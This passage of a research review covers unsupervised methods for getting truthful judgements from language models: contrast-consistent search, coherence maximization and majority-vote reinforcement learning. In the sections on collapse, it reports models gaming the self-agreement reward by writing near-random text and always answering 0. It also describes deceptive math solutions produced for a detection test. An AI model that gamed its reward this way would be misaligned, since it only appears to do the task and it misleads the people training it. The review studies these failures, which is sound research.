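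Contradictions can reveal some of the remaining errors without an answer key. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' examples, two models judge separately whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, they are consistent and agree with each other, just as they would be if they were correct. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models' answers jointly accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. No comparison among the verdicts can find the rest, which is the isolation objection on a small scale.

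Voting among models cannot produce a correct answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that all of them attempted. This is more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models, although with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. When Chen asked the GPQA Diamond questions without answer options, the models all failed on 12.7% of them. Answer options probably hide such failures, because some model is likely to guess correctly when there are only four choices.

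Panels can still be useful when their members make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among models can identify correct answers better than a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning. The paper also found that this depends mainly on how weakly the models' errors are correlated. Chen similarly found that a varied group of models did better than repeated samples from one model of the same quality. But combining models rarely beat the best single model unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on a given question.

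## Can a model learn to tell true from false by making its judgements fit together?

Developers usually teach a model to recognise true statements by giving it examples that people have labelled true or false. The model can learn the labellers' mistakes, and people may be unable to give useful labels for very hard questions. Several research groups have tried to do without labels by searching for a set of judgements that fit together. In some tests their methods have performed nearly as well as training on correct labels, but coherence seems to explain only part of this success.

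### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, called contrast-consistent search. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from these activations whether the text is true. Training a probe normally requires examples labelled true or false. Contrast-consistent search relies instead on the logical rule that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

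They wrote out each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for each version. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions. They then trained a probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

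(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term grows as their sum moves away from 1. A probe could make that term zero by always giving both versions 50%, so the second term penalises this. Probabilities of 90% and 20% give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 50% and 50% give 0.25, and 100% and 0% give zero.

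A probe that reversed every answer would have the same loss, so the method sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups scored higher. Finding that assignment requires labels, although they also described a way to choose one without labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) analyses a related method and treats this choice as a small amount of supervision. In that method, people also supply information when they write the pairs, because they have to know which completion is correct.

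On ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. The probes also seemed robust to misleading prompts. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its probe's accuracy did not fall. This suggested that a model could represent the truth internally while its output was false.

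### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question satisfies them perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question contains the letter k and 0 if it doesn't. A probe could output h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version. Its loss would be

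(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but its answers are unrelated to truth. Another theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives any other set of answers with the same loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that any are simple enough to use. If many probes have equally low loss, which one training finds will depend on other things, such as which features are most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with probes that were supposed to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and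 many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the researchers added a character called Alice to the prompt and assigned her opinion at random too. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the last word of the prompt, "positive" or "negative", matched the word attributed to Alice, without finding any representation of what Alice believes.

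Another experiment avoids that problem, because Alice gave no opinion on the question the probe had to answer. Earlier in the prompt, she identified the topics of texts correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

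The consistency condition may have contributed little to the results of contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations. It gave much the same answers as contrast-consistent search, although it has no consistency condition.

A better method might impose more conditions than consistency under negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect these to rule out silly features such as "Banana" but not the opinions of characters like Alice. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy the same conditions as the model's own knowledge. A single model may therefore contain many rival coherent systems, and more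 tests of consistency may not pick out the true one.

### Labels that predict one another

For coherentists, coherent beliefs must support one another as well as be consistent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), presents a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which comes closer to capturing this mutual support. The method starts with unlabelled statements and a pretrained model. It searches for true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on these pseudo-labels (labels that a model produces for its own training).

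The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For a set D of statements x₁, x₂ and so on, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

P(D) = the sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements)

To calculate one term, the researchers prompt the model with all the other statements and their labels, followed by the remaining statement, and measure the probability that the model gives to that statement's label. The model can give each label a high probability if they all follow an idea it has learned, such as mathematical correctness, but random labels are little help in predicting one another.

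A set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict. To discourage this, Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty I(D), which counts contradictions between pairs of labels. The rules are simple ones, for example that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be correct, or that answer A can't be better than answer B if B is better than A. The complete score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

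where α determines how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking software tests.

If exactly one claim in each opposing pair is true, there are four ways to label them. In two of these, honesty is approved of but correct code is not, or the reverse, which makes the labels hard to predict from one another. The other two are more uniform, with either claims 2 and 4 true or claims 1 and 3 true. Both are logically consistent, but the pretrained model favours the first because of how people use the word "harmless" in its training text. Contrast-consistent search provided no comparable way to tell which of its two groups was true.

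Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds up a set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Choose another statement, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the existing ones. The search favours statements with a logical connection to those already labelled, and it can return to a statement to correct an earlier mistake.
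3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers the score by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a number that falls as the search goes on.

Accepting some changes that lower the score early on keeps the search from settling too soon on a mediocre set of labels. At the starting value of T, which is 10, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time, but once T has fallen to 1, it does so less than 1% of the time. Starting from random labels does little harm. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected many of them.

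### Nearly as good as correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On both, the model classified proposed answers as correct or incorrect. On Alpaca, it judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. The table gives accuracy in percent for versions of Llama 3.1. The last row comes from a test in which the model guessed which of two blog posts a man had written.

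| Task | Internal Coherence Maximization | The dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | not tested |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the model did almost as well with its own labels as with verified ones. On Alpaca, it did better with its own labels than with the dataset's, which each came from one person and were often debatable.

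The gender test mimics the situation the method is meant for, where models are better than the people who would supervise them. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% without any labels. Their answers were easy to check only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also designed a test that the method was bound to fail. They counted any poem that mentioned the sun as better than any that didn't, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. Labels that followed the sun rule would have been very easy to predict from one another, but nothing in the task or in what the model had learned about good poems led the search towards them.

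The largest experiment used a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a faster variant of the method and used them to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. They trained a second reward model on high-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. A third reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. These scores don't directly measure how many of the assistants' statements were true.

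### How much of this was coherence?

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the method works by comparing it with much simpler methods on the same datasets. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on the original paper.

The simplest method was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. These labels contain no information about which statements are true, but the examples show the model what the task is. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompting with correct labels. Much of the apparent improvement in judging truth therefore came from understanding the task better.

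Two further steps accounted for most of the rest: using the model's predictions as the labels in the next prompt, and correcting contradictions among those predictions. Together they recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. Neither step directly maximises mutual predictability, though reusing predictions probably increases it. So coherence seems to help, especially when it simply means removing contradictions, but the elaborate search may add little.

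The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, because the rule for detecting contradictions used the true labels. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were true or both were false, and different labels otherwise. For example, the dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and marks all four false. If a model labels London false because it knows London is a capital, the rule requires it to label the other three false too, including Saint Petersburg, which it might have been unsure about. One easy answer can settle several hard ones this way, even though the rule doesn't reveal the correct label directly. The 90.9% is therefore not good evidence of what a model can do without labels.

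Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. They used the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, but the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers they spoke to had similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

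The gender result also looks less impressive in their tests. Without examples, the model was already right about 75% of the time, ten percentage points more than in the original paper, perhaps because the prompt differed. The model had most of its advantage over the human annotators before anyone searched for coherent labels.

Finally, the close match with correct labels depended on a small training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, the accuracy of fine-tuning on correct labels rose by about ten points. Their simple methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They did not test Internal Coherence Maximization itself on the larger sets. Their explanation is that a little training draws out what a model has already learned, while a lot of training on correct labels teaches it something new. Pseudo-labels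 can draw out what the model has learned but are much less useful for teaching it something new.

### When something else is more prominent than truth

Standard tests may also overstate how well these methods work. In most of them, truth is the most noticeable difference between the examples, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), removes these advantages one at a time. The researchers tested probes and prompting methods, including the technique of reusing a model's predictions as examples. They left out the full Internal Coherence Maximization search because it required a lot of computation and its labels were no more accurate.

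The researchers took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one solution in each pair at random. When the distraction indicated that a character agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers' explanation is that agreement with a person is a more prominent feature to the model than punctuation or grammar.

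A test with real political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave worse results. Each claim had a label for accuracy and an uncorrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers correctly matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Nearly every method's answers still did so when the prompt asked whether the claims were true. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes based on principal component analysis. This is the "Alice" problem without an artificial character, and it is dangerous because the answers would look consistent to anyone who didn't already know which claims were true.

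The balance of correct and incorrect examples had a less predictable effect. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than probes trained on an even mixture, as the researchers expected. To their surprise, probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as those trained on the mixture, or better. In practice, someone without labels wouldn't know how balanced the examples were.

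Some statements have no factual answer, and a good method should give them intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what politics ought to be like. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but none was much more confident about the mathematics than about the political claims. This failure is unsurprising for contrast-consistent search, because its loss rewards a probe for being sure of every answer. The mixture was somewhat artificial, and the two kinds of statement differed so much that some methods separated them by topic.

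Canavan and colleagues hoped that a small foundation would help, so they gave the probes easy, correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, along with the unlabelled hard examples. Some probes learned from both kinds of data at once. In another version, they combined many probes and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy statements. These mixtures sometimes did better than either approach alone, but none did so reliably. The easy labels can rule out some irrelevant features, but a feature that separates true from false in simple arithmetic may not do so in politics.

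These tests used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and mostly simple probes, so the exact figures may not apply to much larger models. But they expose a more general problem, which is that a method that finds whatever pattern organises the examples most clearly succeeds only if that pattern happens to be truth.

### Coherence as joint probability

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a complete set of answers, one for each question, as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives them. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Internal Coherence Maximization differs slightly in that it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

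Their example concerns sauces. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to what someone eats with burgers and with fries:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Another sauce on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

When burgers and fries are considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, at 30% against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup, so it has the highest coherence. A model that answers one question at a time would not choose that combination.

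The example also shows that higher coherence under a perfectly accurate model does not always mean higher accuracy. If the table gives the true probabilities, answering "mayonnaise" twice gives the best chance of getting both questions right. But each of those answers has only a 30% chance of being right, while "mustard" and "ketchup" each have a 35% chance. The more coherent pair is therefore less accurate by the measure Qiu and colleagues use, the expected share of correct answers.

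Joint probability also differs from what philosophers mean by coherence. Two unrelated claims that are each 99% likely have a joint probability of about 98%, though neither supports the other. Shogenji's measure avoids this problem, and Qiu and colleagues use its logarithm in one experiment. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing for sets of related mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it judged each solution separately, but the honest solutions predicted one another better. This is encouraging, since such a small model could hardly have followed the mathematics. But GPT-5 was asked to write the deceptive solutions, and real deceptions might be harder to detect.

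#### What the theorem proves

The theory treats coherence as a defence against overfitting, which happens when a model fits its labelled examples but does badly on new ones. A set of answers with high coherence is one that the pretrained model can encode in few bits. Suppose that researchers have checked N answers chosen at random. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of a complete set of answers with coherence χ differs from its accuracy on the checked ones by at most

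√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

If a large set of answers takes 1,000 bits to encode and researchers have checked 10,000 of them, this margin is about 32 percentage points at 99% confidence. With a million checked answers, it falls to about 3 points. The margin is wide because the guarantee covers every possible set of answers at once, but it is smaller for a more coherent set.

The paper's main theorem is about which model to use to measure coherence. It compares methods that balance accuracy on checked answers against the number of bits needed to encode the whole set. Among these, using the model closest to the process that generated the true answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy in very unlucky cases. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available because it has learned from so much text.

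Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result. The theorem identifies the choice that gives the highest lower limit on accuracy, but a method with a worse limit could still do better in ordinary cases. They have not experimentally compared coherence with other defences against overfitting. The theorem also assumes that the learner has some checked answers to fit. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that maximising coherence alone can have the same effect if the model has already learned from suitable data. The methods in this section mostly work without checked answers, so the conjecture is more relevant to them than the theorem.

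#### What happens without an anchor

In their own test of training-free improvement, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 GSM8K problems at a time to a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. In each round, the model answered some of the problems again, with its current answers to other problems included in the prompt. In early runs, the answers occasionally collapsed into a narrow range, and results varied widely from run to run. They think the procedure was finding answers that were highly coherent but wrong. To prevent this, they drew half of the new answers from the model as it was at the start.

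With this anchor, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds in the best setting. On separate problems not used in the procedure, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. The model had also received further training after pretraining, so people's judgements had already influenced its starting point in more than one way.

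Coherence can also favour a shared style. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, and had it revise its answers 2,048 times in light of one another. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model wrote of "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". There is no reason to think the answers had also become more accurate. The researchers chose this case because the effect was especially clear, and two other cases were less consistent.

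### Does pretraining supply the outside input?

Qiu and colleagues answer a version of the isolation objection by arguing that the search for coherence starts from a pretrained model, which already contains a great deal of information about the world. A conspiracy theory that conflicts with that information will, they argue, be less coherent than the truth. On this account, the training text provides the supervision in an "unsupervised" method.

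This explains the results fairly well. A model can classify solutions to mathematics problems without labels because it has seen a lot of correct mathematics. It can't discover that someone prefers poems about the sun, or work out a stranger's birthday, because it doesn't have that information. This also explains why an anchor to the starting model helps, since outside input has less influence as the model's own answers accumulate.

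One result seems to conflict with Lewis's view that agreement helps only if each report has some credibility of its own. On GSM8K, the pretrained model was right 48% of the time without examples, no better than guessing, but reached 77% after training on its own coherent labels. In the reanalysis, adding a few examples with random labels raised accuracy by about ten points. This suggests that the task's poor wording had hidden some of the model's ability to tell right from wrong solutions, so its judgements had some credibility before the training.

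If pretraining supplies the outside input, these methods resemble weak foundationalism rather than pure coherentism, with the pretrained model as the starting point. This is a weaker starting point than the experience foundationalists usually have in mind, because most of the training text is other people's testimony. The search can combine what many writers knew and may find answers that few of them could have given, but it has no independent way to correct an error that most of them shared.

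Qiu and colleagues say that for the method to succeed, the true set of answers must be more coherent, under the pretrained model, than an average set drawn from that model. Otherwise, the search may settle on something coherent and false. The truth doesn't have to be the most likely answer to every question, so the method can correct some of a model's mistakes. But the condition can fail if a model has learned to favour a systematic false rule, as Krestnikov's small models did when the rule was more common than the truth in their training text. Searching for coherence in such a model could easily strengthen the error. A false rule applied everywhere would be plausible across many related questions, so that kind of plausibility doesn't amount to truthfulness, although Qiu and colleagues suggest at one point that it does.

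They expect better reasoning to help, because a stronger model could find contradictions that are not obvious from the training text. They compare the result to reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced in 1971. To reach it, a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises either until they agree. Philosophers have since built formal models of the process. Philosophers also disagree about whether beliefs should support each other, as they do in Internal Coherence Maximization, since some think this makes the reasoning circular.

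Their historical example is slavery, whose defenders held views that conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. The example also shows the weakness of relying on coherence. A defender of slavery could remove the contradiction either by giving up slavery or by denying that the rights were universal. Something other than consistency has to make the first revision more reasonable. For a language model, that would be its training text, which could make either revision more probable depending on when it was written.

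Researchers add outside input beyond pretraining. They choose questions with clear answers, often make true and false examples equally common, and word the prompt to make truth the obvious thing to look for. They may also use correct labels to decide when to stop, or which of two groups to call true. Each choice makes success more likely, and some would be impossible if nobody knew the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that in that situation a method could fail without anyone noticing. A sample of hard questions with verified answers would reveal the failure, but the methods are meant for cases where no such sample exists.

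## What happens when agreement itself is rewarded?

Internal Coherence Maximization searches for labels that fit together and then trains a model on them. Majority-vote reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding the model for agreeing with itself, so training keeps pushing it toward more agreement. It needs no correct answers and usually raises accuracy at first, but in several experiments accuracy later collapsed.

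### How the reward works

For each question, training repeats the following steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model, with some randomness in each.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, even if fewer than half the samples gave it.
3. Give each sample a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded samples become more likely and the others less likely.
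5. Sample again from the adjusted model and take a new vote.

In a simple version of step 4 applied to a single question, each possible answer has a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the leading answer has a share f of the samples, the update raises its logit by f(1 − f) and lowers the logit of any other answer, with share s, by sf.

Suppose a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24 and gives the correct answer, 408, half the time. It is also given a well-known puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but the model says 10 cents half the time. The table shows each answer's probability in percent, assuming the samples match the model's probabilities exactly. The steps are much larger than in real training.

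| 17 × 24 | Price of the ball | At the start | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (right) | 10 cents (wrong) | 50.0 | 59.4 | 67.8 |
| 398 (wrong) | 5 cents (right) | 30.0 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| 418 (wrong) | $1 (wrong) | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.6 |

The numbers are the same for both questions because the update doesn't depend on which answer is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that the most likely answer gains on every other answer on average, as long as each answer has its own logit. In a real network, answers and questions share parameters, so training on one question also changes the model's answers to other questions.

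### The early gains

In *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a test's questions without the answers, then measured the model's accuracy on the same questions. They had the model answer each question 64 times for the vote and trained it on 32 of those answers. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is the multiple-choice science test.

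| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and training on one test also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on the others. The gains on GPQA are much smaller. Three of the four models began close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their votes carried little information about the right answer.

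Zuo and colleagues say that the method approaches the results of training on the same questions with correct answers. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, found a much wider gap. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 33.2% to 51.6% after training with majority votes, and to 78.7% after training with correct answers. A model trained on the correct answers to a test can memorise them, so 78.7% is an upper limit that a method without labels could not be expected to reach.

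The method also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so *Learning on the Job* (2025) could not use it on coding tests.

### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, using majority votes in place of correct answers, and tested it on other problems. With each collection, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy. With two of them, it did about as well as when trained on correct answers. The third, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition training. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training on correct answers finally reached, and then fell sharply. The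 model also collapsed when the researchers trained it on one of the other collections for more than two passes.

The reward rose suddenly just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

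Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried majority-vote rewards on more models and subjects. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, improved without later collapsing. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper includes two of its answers from step 846. In one, the model correctly worked out that preparing a sucrose solution of a certain strength with 100 grams of water takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. In the other, it correctly derived τ₀/k as the maximum speed of a wheel turned by a torque τ₀ against friction that grows with speed, then again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

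Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model rewarded by majority vote could exploit the vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model could earn it without using its own reasoning.

When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, its samples' agreement with majority votes rose much faster than their accuracy. Agreement reached its limit after about 125 steps, and accuracy stopped improving at about the same time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a small model got better at some AMC problems and worse at others, and attributed the losses to repeated training on wrong majorities.

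### Why training on wrong votes can still help

Zuo and colleagues' training on majority votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so many wrong majorities must have become right. This gain is puzzling because, if each update strengthens whichever answer is already ahead, training should only make the model more confident in its existing answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain the gain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches of questions instead of single ones.

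Training adds up the parameter changes computed from many questions and applies the total to the model. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own question, and the effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors add up.

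Suppose 100 wrong labels each push the parameters one unit away from the correct update. The total is 100 units if all the pushes are in the same direction, but only about 10, the square root of 100, if they are in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. The correct updates share a direction because better reasoning on one problem tends to help with others, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that point in unrelated directions.

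Wilson and colleagues express this as a formula. As the batch grows, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, approaches

ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, s_e is the typical size of the error on one of these questions, and s_g is the typical size of the correct update on a question. The average alignment between two questions is ρ_e for their errors and ρ_g for their correct updates. If 30% of the majorities are wrong, and the errors are as large and as well aligned as the correct updates, the misdirected part is 30% of the size of the correct update. If the errors have no alignment, the misdirected part shrinks to zero, however many majorities are wrong.

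To test this, the researchers used the same samples to calculate the update from rewarding majority answers and the update from rewarding correct answers. They compared the updates' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for noise from the limited number of questions, they estimated a cosine of about 1 in all five models. They left out questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong, since rewarding correct answers then provides no signal. Including these questions for one model made the majority-vote update larger but didn't noticeably change its direction.

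They then reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, and the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one stayed at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Krestnikov's experiments found a similar difference between random and systematic errors in pretraining.

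Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and tested it on problems not used in training. Its majority answer had been wrong on 66 hard problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of them (20%), compared with about 7% from sampling the same model twice. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that had been correct became wrong.

Training on correct answers still did better. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, about 24 percentage points with majority votes and 26 with correct answers. Majority-vote training mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably. Its errors also added up slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would.

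The training runs lasted only 26 steps, used one model and dealt only with mathematics. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the votes may not account for all of the gain. They expect majority votes to fail when the same misconception affects many questions, or when repeated training on the same questions makes errors accumulate.

The votes also have to come from the current model. Votes from the original model were nearly as accurate, with a correct majority on 33% of the questions compared with 35% for the current model. But they supplied only 63% of the correct update, while the current model's votes supplied 98%.

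### How a wrong majority locks in

Hwang and colleagues studied repeated training on the same question. They used 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. In most runs, they trained the model on a single question until one option reached a probability of 95%, when they considered the question decided. In some runs they continued training for 300 steps, and the answer never changed on any of the 1,792 decided questions. One reason is that when every sample agrees, f is 1, so f(1 − f) in the simple update above is zero and the votes no longer change anything.

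The outcome usually depends on a short race between the two most likely answers. Each vote uses only a few samples, often eight in these experiments, so the second most likely answer sometimes wins by chance. A few lucky votes early on can put it ahead, after which the reward increases its lead. When each answer has its own logit and training takes small steps, the probability that the runner-up wins is

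P(Y > g / (σ√η))

where Y is a random number from the standard normal distribution, g is the initial gap between the two logits, η is the step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. If the gap is zero, each answer has an even chance. If the gap equals the noise term σ√η, the runner-up wins about 16% of the time, and if it is twice as large, about 2%. Smaller steps reduce the noise and so help the answer that starts ahead, whether or not it is right. For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions, so on those questions the noise would help.

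The formula did poorly on real networks because it ignores the parameters that answers share. When training makes the unpopular answers less likely, it also lowers the probability of whichever leading answer is more closely linked to them. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and simulated the competition between the leading answers. Without using any results from the actual training, the simulation predicted which answer would win better than a statistical model fitted to those results.

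Training on several questions together also made the initial leader less likely to win. It won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, but would have won 83% of the time if the model had trained on each question separately. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that a question's answer depends heavily on the rest of the batch.

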